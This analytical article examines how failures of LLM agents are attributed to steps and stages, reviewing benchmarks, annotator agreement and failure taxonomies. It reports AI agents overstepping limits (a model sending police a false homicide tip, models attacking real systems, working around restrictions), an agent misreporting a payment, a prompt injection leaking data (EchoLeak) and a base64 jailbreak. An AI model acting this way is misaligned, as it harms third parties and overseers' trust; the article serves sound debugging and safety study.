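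Even with complete traces, people disagreed about where a failure began. Three annotators with experience of debugging such systems independently labelled Chen and colleagues' runs. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. The score for the step is below 0.667, the lowest value that Krippendorff's guideline accepts for even tentative conclusions. The annotators then discussed their differences until they all agreed, so the published labels look more certain than the initial judgements were.

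Chen and colleagues also use a different definition, looking for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, they blame the fact-checking agent's step, because the run was still recoverable until then. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, the decisive step would be the invention, since correcting it would have been enough to prevent the failure. Barke and colleagues likewise look for the first failure from which the agents never recover, and on that basis they rejected one of the Who&When labels. The agent in charge had recovered from the labelled error by handing the job to a different agent, and the run failed only later, when it made up a file path.

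Kim and colleagues (2026) go further in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* and argue that many failures have no single right answer. They had three experts independently review 289 logs, mark every step that contributed to the failure, explain why, and describe what the agent should have done. Of all the steps that anyone marked, all three experts agreed on 16.2%, two agreed on 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. Disagreement between two experts reached about 60%. Some of it came from different ideas of how to do the task. For example, an expert who thinks the agent should have searched the web first will mark an attempt to write code as an error, even if another expert considers it reasonable.

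MP-Bench, a benchmark by In and colleagues, ranks the steps by how many experts marked each one. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how many runs marked each one, and compared the two rankings on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top places. On systems designed by people, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and random guessing scored 0.13. On automatically assembled systems, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31. They conclude that the models' poor results on Who&When came from flawed scoring rather than a lack of ability.

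The first half of MP-Bench's argument is better supported than the second. MP-Bench shows that experts disagree about which steps contributed to a failure, but its annotators had to mark every contributing step, while Who&When's had to mark only the earliest decisive one. Two experts could agree about where a run went wrong and still differ over how many of the later symptoms to mark, and MP-Bench would count that as disagreement. The 0.64 from Chen and colleagues is better evidence of disagreement about a single step, because their annotators were looking for just one.

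The models' better scores are also hard to interpret, since In and colleagues changed the scoring along with the question. Ranking scores give partial credit for including the right steps in roughly the right order, while exact-match scoring gives no credit unless the first choice is correct. A ranking score of 0.44 therefore can't be compared with an exact-match score of 14.2%. To show that exact-match scoring caused the lower result, they would need to score the same answers to the same question both ways.

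Other evidence points to weaknesses in the models and methods of 2025. The labels in Who&When still give one answer per run, but accuracy on them has roughly tripled. Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models. On the shorter traces, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters named the right step 12.7% of the time when prompted step by step, while a classifier reading its internal activity was right 47.6% of the time. The labels therefore can't have limited the prompted model to 12.7%, although the classifier was trained on labelled failures and may have learned patterns in the labels, such as where errors tend to fall.

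Ambiguous labels may matter more as accuracy approaches the level at which annotators disagree with each other. A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, gives some idea of the effect of ambiguity, because its creators planted the errors and so knew where they were. Jin and colleagues ran the same model with the same step-by-step prompt on both datasets. It found 63.6% of the planted errors, but 32.0% of the annotated ones in Who&When's shorter traces and 19.0% in the longer ones. Ambiguity explains only part of this gap, because planted errors are probably easier to spot and random guessing also does better on Who&When Pro, at 25.7%. ReCast reached 91.4% on the planted errors after training on similar ones, so that figure is a poor guide to how it would do on a company's real failures.

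It therefore makes sense for an investigator to state which definition they are using and to record the second and third candidate steps. A study by In and colleagues found that combining answers from different companies' models produced better rankings than asking one model three times, and this is an easy way to get those candidates.

### The decisive step in the invoice run

In the invoice run, the agent searched the mailbox at step 2, noted £4,180 as the amount due at step 3, decided not to ask the clerk at step 4 and paid at step 5. The clerk, not the agent, made the request at step 1, and a better report at step 6 would have come too late to affect the payment.

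Suppose first that the scanned correction was in the prompt. The agent could have noted £1,480 at step 3, and would presumably then have paid that amount. Asking the clerk at step 4 or entering the right figure at step 5 would also have prevented the loss. Steps 3, 4 and 5 all pass the test, so t* = 3, the earliest of them.

If the mail tool dropped the image but a file name showed that a correction existed, the agent could not have written £1,480 at step 3. It could still have noted that £4,180 might be out of date, which would have given it a reason to ask. Step 3 is again the decisive step, unless the agent had another tool that could open scans and should have used it at step 2.

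If the prompt contained no hint of the correction, the agent had only one invoice with one amount, and it was reasonable to note that amount without asking about it. Changing step 4 would still have saved the money, but step 4 contained no mistake. In that case, none of the agent's actions is decisive, and the fault lies in the mail tool. The formula leaves out the tool because it covers only the model's actions.

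The other definition picks out a different step even when the scan was in the prompt. By Chen and colleagues' reasoning about checkers, the failure belongs to step 4 if considering whether to ask counts as a check, because the error at step 3 was recoverable as long as the agent might still ask. Their formal version is stricter, since it requires every possible continuation to fail. The agent could have changed its mind until it paid, so step 5 is the decisive step if the payment can't be reversed.

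So the failure in this one trace began at step 3, 4 or 5, depending on the definition, even though the facts are undisputed. Step 3 involves perception and analysis, step 4 is a decision, and step 5 is an action. Because each pass through the agent's loop runs from perception to action, looking for the earliest correctable error will tend to attribute failures to perception or analysis, while looking for the last chance to recover will tend to attribute them to decision or action. A company that switches between these two definitions could see its agent's failures appear to move from one stage to another without any change in the agent.

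## Deciding which stage failed

Once an investigator has chosen a step, the stage label depends on what went wrong in it. In the invoice run, the agent noted the wrong amount at step 3, but that doesn't show whether it missed the correction or misunderstood it. Ezell and colleagues have made the fullest proposal for judging this in agents. Their four functions match the four stages, although they call perception "observation" and analysis "understanding".

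### Seventeen types of error

Ezell and colleagues treat the agent's own errors, which they call cognitive errors, as the last link in a chain of causes, after system factors and contextual factors. System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next, and include the training data, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffold. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Contextual factors vary with the run and include the wording of the task, the tools and the available information. For example, a customer-support agent might give generic advice because a limit on requests has blocked its access to the customer's order history.

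A stage label therefore explains only part of a failure. If an agent follows instructions on a web page to send private data to a stranger, the scaffold's weak filtering is a system factor, the malicious page is a contextual factor, and the agent's compliance is a cognitive error. Each calls for a repair by a different person. For example, the developer can improve the filter, and the company using the agent can block the page.

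The cognitive errors come with a list of types:

| Function | What the agent fails to do | Types of error |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Detect inputs and give them appropriate attention | Expecting the wrong information; missing relevant information; attending to irrelevant information; having too little memory for everything relevant |
| Understanding | Work out what inputs mean for the task and for each other | Drawing conclusions from too little information, from misleading information or from false assumptions; misinterpreting information |
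| Decision-making | Consider, evaluate and choose between courses of action | Misinterpreting what the user or developer wants; choosing or ranking goals wrongly; forgetting a goal; considering an unworkable option; considering too few options; judging options by the wrong criteria |
| Action execution | Carry out the actions properly | Not acting; not monitoring for errors; acting incorrectly, for example with a badly formed tool call |

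The grouping follows Xing and colleagues (2017) and comes from human reliability analysis in nuclear power. Engineers in that field usually estimate in advance how likely people, such as control-room operators, are to fail at a task. Someone investigating an agent instead starts from a failure and works backwards.

An agent also differs from a human operator. Ezell and colleagues warn against assuming that it has a human-like mind, and say that the four functions may not map perfectly onto what it does. They define cognitive errors as observable flaws in an agent's outputs or behaviour, but nobody can observe an agent failing to notice a document. An investigator sees that the document was in the prompt and that the later text didn't use it, and infers that the agent failed to notice it. The label is therefore a hypothesis about the cause, and Ezell and colleagues also describe its use that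 way.

Some of the error types could belong under more than one function. Misinterpreting information counts as an error of understanding, but misinterpreting what the user wants counts as an error of decision-making, even though the user's wishes also reach the model as text. Ignoring a tool's error message counts as an error of action execution, although it could equally be a failure to notice it. Two careful investigators could therefore agree about what the agent did and still choose different labels.

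### Four questions in order

Asking the same questions in the same order removes some of this freedom. The definitions of the four functions suggest these:

1. Was the information that the agent needed in its input, and did the agent take it up?
2. Did the agent interpret that information correctly?
3. Given that interpretation, was its choice reasonable?
4. Did the tool call match the choice?

The first question answered "no" determines the label: perception for question 1, analysis for question 2, decision for question 3 and action for question 4. The remaining questions are still worth answering, because a run can fail at more than one stage.

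The two halves of question 1 lead to different repairs. Ezell and colleagues mention a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because its scaffold doesn't pass on all the error messages. This is a system factor because the model never received those messages, and the repair is to the scaffold. If the messages were in the prompt and the model ignored them, it made an observation error. If the agent could have opened the full log but chose not to, the gap in its input results from that earlier choice, and the investigator should ask the four questions about that step.

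Question 3 begins with "given that interpretation" because a sensible choice can follow from a false belief. An agent that has good reason to think the company owes £4,180 acts reasonably when it pays £4,180. Without this condition, almost every misreading would also count as a bad decision, and the decision label would add little information. But an agent that notes that the amount is uncertain and pays anyway has still made a poor choice, given its own interpretation.

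Ezell and colleagues illustrate the four functions with a coding assistant that adds the payment service Stripe to a web application. The assistant fails at observation if it overlooks an existing endpoint (an address through which other software uses the application) and plans a duplicate. It fails at understanding if it doesn't realise that a subscription requires repeated billing. It fails at decision-making if it builds its own form for card details when Stripe supplies safer ones, and at action execution if it leaves out error handling when writing the code.

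These labels are clear because each example comes with an explanation. Someone who found only the duplicate endpoint in the finished code would not know which stage had failed, because three different failures could produce identical code. The assistant might have missed the original endpoint (perception), read it and mistaken it for abandoned test code (analysis), or recognised it and decided to write a cleaner one (decision).

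The right label for the missing error handling depends on what the assistant planned. If it planned to include error handling and then left it out, the code did not match the plan and the action label is right. If it never planned any, the code matched the plan, so the answer to question 4 is "yes" and the fault lies in the plan or in a mistaken belief that payments don't fail. Ezell and colleagues' action category is broader than question 4, so an investigator using the questions will probably assign fewer action labels than one working from the list.

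### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Copilot that attackers could exploit by hiding instructions in an email. Public information was consistent with a failure at either the analysis or the decision stage, and the four questions add a third possibility.

The model acted on the hidden instructions, so its input contained them and it processed them. But to refuse them, it also needed information showing that they came from an outsider. If Copilot's scaffold put the email into the prompt without marking it as outside material, that information may have been missing, in which case the answer to question 1 would be "no". If the source was clearly marked and the model still misidentified the text as the user's request, the failure was in analysis. If it identified the source correctly and followed the instructions anyway, the failure was in decision. A failure in action is the least likely, since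 nothing suggests that the model's output differed from its decision.

The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. Marking the source of every document would help a model that lacked that information, but not one that had it and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues are more confident about the system factors, because the scaffold evidently stopped neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. A filter that catches either would prevent the leak, whichever stage had failed. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public record still doesn't show which stage failed.

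### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of behaviour as submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have done so, without identifying which stage failed.

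Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account. The model's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Its instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but they "did not rule out form submissions". On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model found a police tip form. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the website contained no description of the perpetrator. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

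The police found the submission in the site's records only after Anthropic told them about it in October. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The model had read at least part of the page, because the tip included the street's name. If the page also made clear that the form belonged to a police department, the answer to question 1 is "yes". The answer to question 4 is probably "yes" too, because the model filled in the form and sent it, and the fields it left blank are consistent with the ban on entering personal data.

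That leaves questions 2 and 3. Anthropic said that the model seemed to have been "producing example content for the task" and had not set out to deceive the police. The model may have taken the form for a practice exercise and not realised that anyone would read the tip, which would be an analysis failure. Or it may have known that the form was live and given no weight to the consequences, which would be a decision failure. Anthropic's explanation fits either stage, and the company said its view might change with further analysis.

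The instruction against submitting "anything destructive" makes the failure harder to classify, because the model may have judged that a made-up tip was not destructive. Misinterpreting what the developer wanted is a decision-making error under Ezell and colleagues' list, but an analysis failure under the four questions, because the model interpreted an instruction wrongly. An investigator who switched from the list to the questions would change the label without learning anything new about the run.

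Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its report to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence would usually be a decision failure, but it fits the tip poorly, because the published account mentions no obstacle for the model to work around.

The contextual factors are easier to identify than the stage that failed. The task sent the model to arbitrary live pages, and the instructions did not cover forms. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations while it checks its monitoring. If live access had been off in July, the model could not have sent the tip, whether it had misunderstood the form or ignored the consequences.

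An earlier set of incidents provides better evidence for separating the two stages. In several cybersecurity tests, Claude models attacked real systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude "was told it was operating in a simulation without internet access", while a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then edited one transcript to include stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged that real-world harm was more likely. A false belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't fully explain its behaviour, and there is good reason to add a decision label. The Philadelphia case has no such published comparison.

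### Hidden instructions, invented facts and faulty tools

Prompt injection, the technique used in EchoLeak, is hard to label because recognising an instruction and deciding whether to obey it can be difficult to separate in a language model. A similar problem arises with models that refuse a harmful request in plain English but comply when it is in base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. Ezell and colleagues call this an understanding failure because the model doesn't recognise the encoded text as a malicious request. But the model must have decoded the request well enough to follow it, so one could equally argue that it understood the request and failed to apply its usual standard for refusing. The label depends on whether "understanding" includes recognising that a request is harmful, and investigators need to settle that before they compare cases.

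Invented facts also fall under different stages depending on how the agent used them. Suppose an agent can't find a supplier's bank details, makes up a plausible account number and later pays into it. If it treated the number as correct, it drew a conclusion from too little information, which is an analysis failure. If its reasoning shows that it knew the number was a placeholder, using it was a decision failure. If the real number was in the prompt and the model overlooked it, the first "no" is at question 1. The stage is also unclear for the sighting in the Philadelphia tip, because the model may have written it as sample text without treating it as a fact. Such inventions are usually called "hallucinations", but the word covers all of these cases and so can't serve as a stage label.

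Ezell and colleagues' list has no entry for failure to ask, and an investigator could place it under at least three functions. An agent that never asks about an unclear amount may have drawn a conclusion from too little information (understanding), considered too few options (decision-making) or failed to act (action execution). Applying the four questions gives a more definite label if the trace contains enough reasoning. If the agent had grounds for doubt and showed no sign of noticing them, the failure was in perception or analysis. If it recognised the doubt and went ahead, the failure was in decision. If it decided to ask but sent no question, the failure was in action. The agent in the invoice run considered asking and decided not to, which is evidence for a decision label. But it may have decided not to because it had already misread the amount as certain, which would point to an earlier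 failure.

When an agent makes a correct call to a faulty tool, as when the bank's software sends £4,180 instead of the £1,480 requested, the answer to all four questions can be "yes". Ezell and colleagues would record a contextual factor, a tool that did not work as intended. An investigator who had to choose one of the four stages would probably choose action, because the harm occurred there, and might then try to correct a model that had made no error. The labelling form therefore needs a "no agent error" option.

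The agent may still make an error at the next step. Suppose the bank's software replies that it sent £4,180, and the agent reports that it paid £1,480. The reply is now part of the input, so the same questions apply again. The agent may have overlooked the figure, misunderstood it, or noticed the mismatch and chosen not to mention it. The list places failure to respond to a tool's feedback under action execution without distinguishing these cases. If the reply instead falsely confirms a payment of £1,480, the agent has no sign of a problem unless it can check the bank balance.

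### Whether investigators would choose the same label

Many cases are borderline, so stage labels are useful only if different people assign them consistently. A company that counts 40 perception failures and 10 decision failures might spend its money on better document reading. But if another investigator would have reversed those numbers, the count depends more on who assigned the labels than on how the agent failed.

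Safety researchers have sorted human errors in similar ways for decades. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Shappell and Wiegmann described in 2000, has four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, the conditions that precede an unsafe act, and the act itself. Analysts start with the act and work upwards through 18 categories, according to *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management*. They can then look for statistical links between categories and choose measures to address them.

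*Identifying the paths of activated failures of human-automation interaction* (Li, Greaves and colleagues, 2016) used these categories to analyse 257 reports of incidents involving cockpit automation. Problems in crew resource management, which covers how a crew communicates and shares its work, made decision errors about 3.6 times more likely, perceptual errors 2.9 times and skill-based errors 12.7 times. If analysts can't reliably tell a perceptual error from a decision error, the difference between 2.9 and 3.6 means little. The analysis also has no separate error category for misunderstanding, so even if analysts agreed perfectly, that would not show that people can separate analysis from perception and decision.

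Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches that two people would get by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

As with Krippendorff's alpha, a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. If two investigators give the same stage label to 70 of 100 failures and each uses the four labels equally often, they would agree on about 25 by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. If each instead assigns 70% of the failures to analysis and 10% to each of the other stages, they would agree on about 52 by chance, and kappa falls to about 0.38. Reporting only the 70% agreement would hide this difference, which matters because an agent's failures may be concentrated in one stage.

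Figures from surgery are encouraging. In *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization*, reviewers looked for non-technical errors in 430 cases in which a surgical patient had died. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.85 for decision-making, 0.79 for situation awareness, 0.89 for communication and teamwork, and 0.92 for leadership. For all four areas together, kappa was 0.69, and the reviewers agreed overall in 84.9% of cases.

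The reviewers had refined their tool after an earlier trial on other cases, and most of the agreement scores had improved. Agreement on decision-making rose from 0.80 to 0.85. Situation awareness was the exception, falling from 0.89 to 0.79. The different cases may explain some of the change, but practice and clearer instructions evidently don't guarantee better agreement in every category.

People can therefore agree fairly well that a colleague made a poor decision or lost track of the situation. But situation awareness usually includes both noticing what is happening and understanding what it means, so reviewers who use that category don't have to separate perception from analysis, as the four stages require. The surgical figures therefore don't show how well reviewers would agree on that boundary, which is one of the hardest to judge from an agent's trace. Reviewers of surgery can also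 use established medical practice to decide what a competent team should have done, while many agent tasks have no comparable standard.

Ezell and colleagues don't report testing whether investigators using their four functions would agree. Chen, Wang and colleagues found an agreement score of 0.64 for the decisive step in failed agent runs, but that score measures agreement on where a failure began, not on which function failed. Two people could choose different steps and assign both to decision, or choose the same step and disagree about whether the agent had misread a document or never noticed it.

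People often disagree about how to classify AI incidents, so the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, hosts several classification schemes. Sidhu and colleagues explain that its approach assumes reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. One of these schemes, which covers technical causes, marks each cause as "known" or "potential". The same labels would suit stage failures. EchoLeak would have potential failures in perception, analysis and decision, none of them known, and the Philadelphia tip would have potential failures in analysis and decision.

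A company could also measure how well two people agree on the causes of its own agent's failures before relying on the labels. They would label the same failed runs without conferring, using the same traces and instructions, and then calculate kappa. They should keep the original labels even if they later settle their differences. If most of their disagreements are between perception and analysis, the company could count those failures together and check a sample of the prompts to see whether the missing information had reached the model.

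## Failures that do not fit the four stages

With the four labelling questions, an investigator assigns each failure to a predefined stage. Other researchers have started from failed runs and grouped the failures they found. Some of their groups resemble perception, analysis, decision or action, as we would expect if agent failures divided naturally into those stages. But most of the schemes also have categories for lost memories, missing checks or runs that never end, and only one has a category close to perception.

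### Six schemes drawn from failed runs

Lu, Li and Huo (2025), in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, ran three agent frameworks with two models on 34 tasks in web crawling, data analysis and file handling. Of the 204 runs, 104 failed. The paper sorts the failures into three phases (planning, execution and response generation) with 19 causes. It illustrates the most common cause in each phase but doesn't report how many of the 104 failures fell into each. The response generation phase mixes badly formatted answers with conversations that were too long for the model and runs that reached the turn limit.

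Zhu, Liu and colleagues annotated 200 failed runs for *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (2025). Half the runs came from simulated physical tasks and the rest from web shopping and general assistant work. Their AgentErrorTaxonomy has five categories: memory, reflection, planning, action and system. Reflection is the agent's judgement of its own progress and results, and "system" covers step limits, tool failures and environment faults.

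The debugging method AgentDebug looks for errors at every step, picks the critical one and writes feedback for another attempt. The conference version of the paper, *AgentDebug*, reports 24% higher accuracy than the strongest alternative for a fully correct diagnosis and 17% higher accuracy for finding the step with the critical error. The feedback raised task success by a relative 26%.

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested AgentDebug with the model Qwen3-235B and got weaker results. On AgentDebug's own benchmark, the method found the exact step in 20% to 36% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 9% to 33% for a plain prompt to the same model. On customer-service runs from another benchmark, it found the exact step in only 26% of cases, compared with 43% for the plain prompt. *TRAJDEBUG* presents a rival method, but the reversal suggests that AgentDebug's categories,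 or the prompts built on them, suit the tasks they came from.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides failures into reasoning, control flow and action. Control flow covers runs that stop too soon, continue after the task is finished or repeat steps for no reason. The researchers created 303 failed runs by inserting ten types of fault into successful ones, in roughly equal numbers, so the share of each type can't show how often such failures occur. Their diagnostic tool included the right type among its answers in 42% to 46% of cases, while a model given only the trace and the list of types did so in 18% to 21%.

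*TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues) analysed about 10,000 runs by seven models on four benchmarks. Its categories are action–plan failures, monitoring failures and outcome-evaluation failures. The last two concern how the agent supervises its own work.

In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) read 142 failed runs by three models in airline bookings, retail, file handling, customer records and medical records. For each run, they found the first part of the task that went wrong and classified the failure as exploration (the agent failed to gather information), exploitation (it failed to use what it had) or resource exhaustion (it ran out of turns or tokens). Of GPT-4.1's 53 failures, 16 were exploration (30%), 25 were exploitation (47%) and 12 were resource exhaustion (23%).

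The largest set of labelled failures comes from groups of agents that share a task. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) labelled 1,642 runs on seven frameworks with MAST, a scheme of 14 failure modes in three categories: system design (44.2% of failures), misalignment between agents (32.3%) and task verification (23.5%).

The table below assigns each category to a stage if its definition allows. Categories marked "No place" describe something outside a single pass through the agent's loop, such as a relation between passes, between agents, or between the agent and its software. The last column gives shares of naturally occurring failures. The Aegis shares are for GPT-4.1, and the table regroups MAST's 14 modes by stage.

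| Scheme | Category | Stage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Planning | Decision | – |
| | Execution | Analysis or action | – |
| | Response generation | Action for bad formatting; otherwise no place | – |
| AgentErrorTaxonomy | Memory | No place: memory | – |
| | Reflection | No place: checking | – |
| | Planning | Decision | – |
| | Action | Action | – |
| | System | No place: scaffold and tools | – |
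| Bi and colleagues | Reasoning | Perception, analysis or decision | – |
| | Control flow | Decision for stopping early; otherwise no place | – |
| | Action | Action | – |
| TRACE | Action and plan | Decision or action | – |
| | Monitoring | No place: checking | – |
| | Outcome evaluation | No place: checking | – |
| Aegis | Not finding the information | Perception | 24.5% |
| | Losing track of its position | No place: memory | 5.7% |
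| | Misprocessing tool output | Analysis | 26.4% |
| | Breaking domain rules or user instructions | Analysis or decision | 20.8% |
| | Running out of turns or tokens | No place: stopping | 22.6% |
| MAST | Ignoring another agent's input | Perception | 1.9% |
| | Disobeying the task or role | Analysis or decision | 13.3% |
| | Failing to ask; drifting off the task | Decision | 14.2% |
| | Acting against its own reasoning | Action | 13.2% |
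| | Stopping too early | Decision | 6.2% |
| | Repeating steps; not knowing when to stop | No place: stopping | 28.1% |
| | Missing or wrong checks | No place: checking | 17.3% |
| | Losing or restarting the conversation | No place: memory | 5.0% |
| | Withholding information from another agent | No place: coordination | 0.9% |

Sorted this way, about 51% of MAST's failures fit none of the four stages, compared with 28% of those in Aegis. Both figures depend on judgement calls. For example, repeating a finished step could also count as a decision failure, since the agent decided to repeat it. Classifying both repetition and failure to stop as decision failures would reduce MAST's figure to 23%.

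The schemes also have gaps. AgentErrorTaxonomy has no obvious category for an invoice correction that the agent never noticed. Bi and colleagues distinguish information that never reached the prompt from information that the model overlooked, but they count both as reasoning failures, so a total for reasoning would mix scaffold faults with model faults. MAST does have an entry for failing to ask, and Barke and colleagues include a question about it in their checklist.

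MAST has better evidence of agreement between annotators than the four stages do. Three experts reached a kappa of 0.88 after three rounds of labelling and revising the definitions, and people applying the finished scheme to two new systems reached 0.79. A language model produced most of the labels for the 1,642 runs, and its kappa with the experts was 0.77. Agreement is probably high partly because annotators can see a repeated step in a trace, whereas they have to infer a misunderstanding. But labelling a step as repeated is of limited use because it doesn't identify the cause. The agent may have forgotten the result, misread an error message or received a faulty reply from a tool.

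### What falls outside, and why

An agent can perceive a fact correctly at step 2 and lose it by step 40 because the scaffold shortened the prompt or the agent's saved note was too brief. When this happens, the agent may still have perceived everything correctly at both steps. *AgentSpec* (2026), which tested agents on simulated physical tasks, found that they often lost track of the task, mistook finished work for the current goal and fell into loops.

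*BrainMem* (2026) shows how such failures can be given other labels. Without added memory, an agent using GPT-4o failed 131 tasks in a simulated home. Annotators attributed most of these failures to reasoning and planning, and 5% to perception. With added memory, the agent failed 75 tasks. Planning errors fell considerably, and reflection errors disappeared. A team relying on the labels would probably have worked on the planner. The result shows that a planning label can be a poor guide to what needs fixing, though it doesn't prove that missing memory caused the original failures, since added memory could also compensate for weak planning.

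A "memory failure" can mean that the agent never received the information or that it drew the wrong conclusion from it. These failures belong to different stages, so making memory a fifth stage would not solve the problem. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tested systems that store memories and retrieve them later. Three of them had retrieved the right memory but misused it in 61% to 62% of their errors. In tests where a memory conflicted with other evidence, two systems failed almost entirely at retrieval, while another usually retrieved the memory and then answered wrongly.

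Checking falls outside the four stages for a different reason. A check examines the agent's own earlier work, and when the agent skips it, there is no faulty step to label. In one MAST example, a team of agents wrote and reviewed a chess program, but the review checked little more than whether the code compiled. The agents never tested the program against the rules of chess, and it was unusable. Adding a check of the overall goal to the same framework raised task success by 15.6%. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) classifies 15.6% of the errors in its annotated traces as self-evaluation errors, compared with 19.7% as planning errors.

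Many errors do no lasting harm because the agent corrects them. Qi and colleagues examined 50 failed runs and found 381 errors, of which 50 were decisive. The agents later repaired 62% of the other 331. A stage label on the decisive error explains how it arose, but not why the agent failed to repair it when agents repaired most of the others. In the invoice run, a label for step 3 omits that the agent reported success at step 6 without comparing the payment with the documents in the mailbox.

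Stopping too early, or to ask a needless question, is easier to assign to a stage, because ending the run is one of the choices available at each step. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the planner halted the run by asking the user to confirm a method that the task had already specified. Never stopping is harder to assign to any one step. In another of their examples, the failure lay in the sequence of steps. An extra space in a column name caused an error, and the agent reasonably tried fetching the whole row instead, but it got an empty result and kept failing until it reached the limit on attempts. An engineer surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) described agents that solve the task and then keep calling outside services until those services cut them off.

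Another engineer in that survey thought coordination caused bigger problems in groups of agents than individual tool failures did. MAST classifies 32.3% of failures as misalignment between agents, which seems to support this, but much of that category consists of failures an agent could have on its own, such as drifting off the task or acting against its own reasoning. Withholding information, which requires a second agent, accounts for only 0.9%.

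Faults in the scaffold or tools can produce failures that look like the agent's. In ten of GPT-4.1's eleven medical failures in Aegis, the agent had not found all the information it needed. Often a tool had returned only part of a patient's records by default, and the agent did not realise that more existed. After Song and colleagues improved the tools, for example by having them report the number of records, failures of this kind fell from ten to zero. Four other runs then failed because the agent gathered so much data that it ran out of tokens. A perception label would have been accurate for the original failures, but the tool was what needed fixing. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* notes that a system with human approval may also fail because developers programmed the approval process incorrectly, even if the agent and the reviewer both do their jobs.

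### The same four stages, repeated

One can argue that none of these failures needs a new category. When an agent checks its work, it goes through the four stages again: it perceives the work, analyses it, decides whether to accept it and acts. Retrieving a memory is perceiving stored text. When two agents work together, sending a message is an action and reading it is perception.

This works well for MAST's main example of withheld information. A supervising agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address and a password. The phone agent opened the documentation, which gave the username as the account's phone number, and entered the email address anyway. After the login failed, it told the supervisor the details were wrong and asked for the correct ones, without mentioning the phone number. More failed logins followed.

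The supervisor never received the rule about usernames, so its part in the failure traces back to the phone agent's earlier steps. The phone agent had the rule in its prompt when it first tried to log in, but either overlooked it (perception) or failed to apply it to the email address (analysis). Correcting that step would probably have prevented the rest of the failure, and the investigator can find it without a coordination category. Better messages between the agents would also have helped, but as a secondary safeguard.

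The same approach hides the cause of a failure described in Aegis. An agent working with customer records gathered all the handling times it needed but miscalculated their average. The information was in the prompt and the agent used it, so the four questions lead to an analysis label, which suggests the model is bad at averages. But when Song and colleagues gave the model only the list of times, it consistently got the average right. They concluded that the other material in the prompt, such as instructions and earlier tool results, had distracted it.

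That material had accumulated over earlier passes, each of which may have been faultless. Someone who labelled every pass would still record only one analysis error, at the point where the average went wrong, and would not record the crowded prompt. Song and colleagues addressed errors of this kind by having the tools do more of the sorting and arithmetic. This and their other changes to the tools raised success rates by 6.7% to 12.5%, depending on the type of work, with no change to the model.

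### Learning categories from each system's traces

Another option is to drop the universal list and derive categories from each system's failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this, but acknowledges that no controlled experiment shows that the procedure improves an agent. Its author had used an early list of categories that missed the most common failures in the project's traces.

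*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) automates the process with a method first named ATLAS and later AdaMAST. A language model reads a sample of a system's traces, works out what the agents do and proposes failure codes with evidence for each. It sorts the codes by whether the repair would go in the software around the agents, one agent's role, or knowledge of the subject. It then merges duplicates and removes codes that the traces don't support. Four language models then label traces that weren't used to write the codes. If their average kappa is below 0.75, the method revises the codes and repeats the test. This tests whether the models apply the codes consistently, but the codes could still be wrong.

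The resulting codes can be very specific. For an agent answering science questions, one code covers derivations that are numerically consistent but break a physical law, a failure that a general list is unlikely to include.

Experts also seem to recognise the learned categories. *TRAIL* (2025) is a set of traces that experts labelled using a hand-made list of error types. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues had the same models label 117 of these traces, once with TRAIL's list and once with the learned categories. The models' agreement with the experts on the broad area of failure was 0.516 with TRAIL's list and 0.682 with the learned categories.

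The gains in performance are less clear. On 50 software repairs, an agent succeeded 25 times on its own, 30 times when it paused to criticise its work freely, 34 times when it checked its work against MAST's list and 35 times with the learned codes. A different agent succeeded in 96 of 150 runs without a list, 101 with MAST and 106 with the learned codes. A larger test used the lists to guide the automatic redesign of an agent, which then answered 655 olympiad problems. It scored 89.5% with MAST and 91.9% with the learned codes, but each figure comes from a single redesign.

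Using a list of codes can also make judgments less accurate. When Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues made a model go through the codes one by one before predicting whether a run had succeeded, its accuracy fell by 13 to 24 percentage points because it predicted failure too often. Human investigators with a long checklist might make the same mistake.

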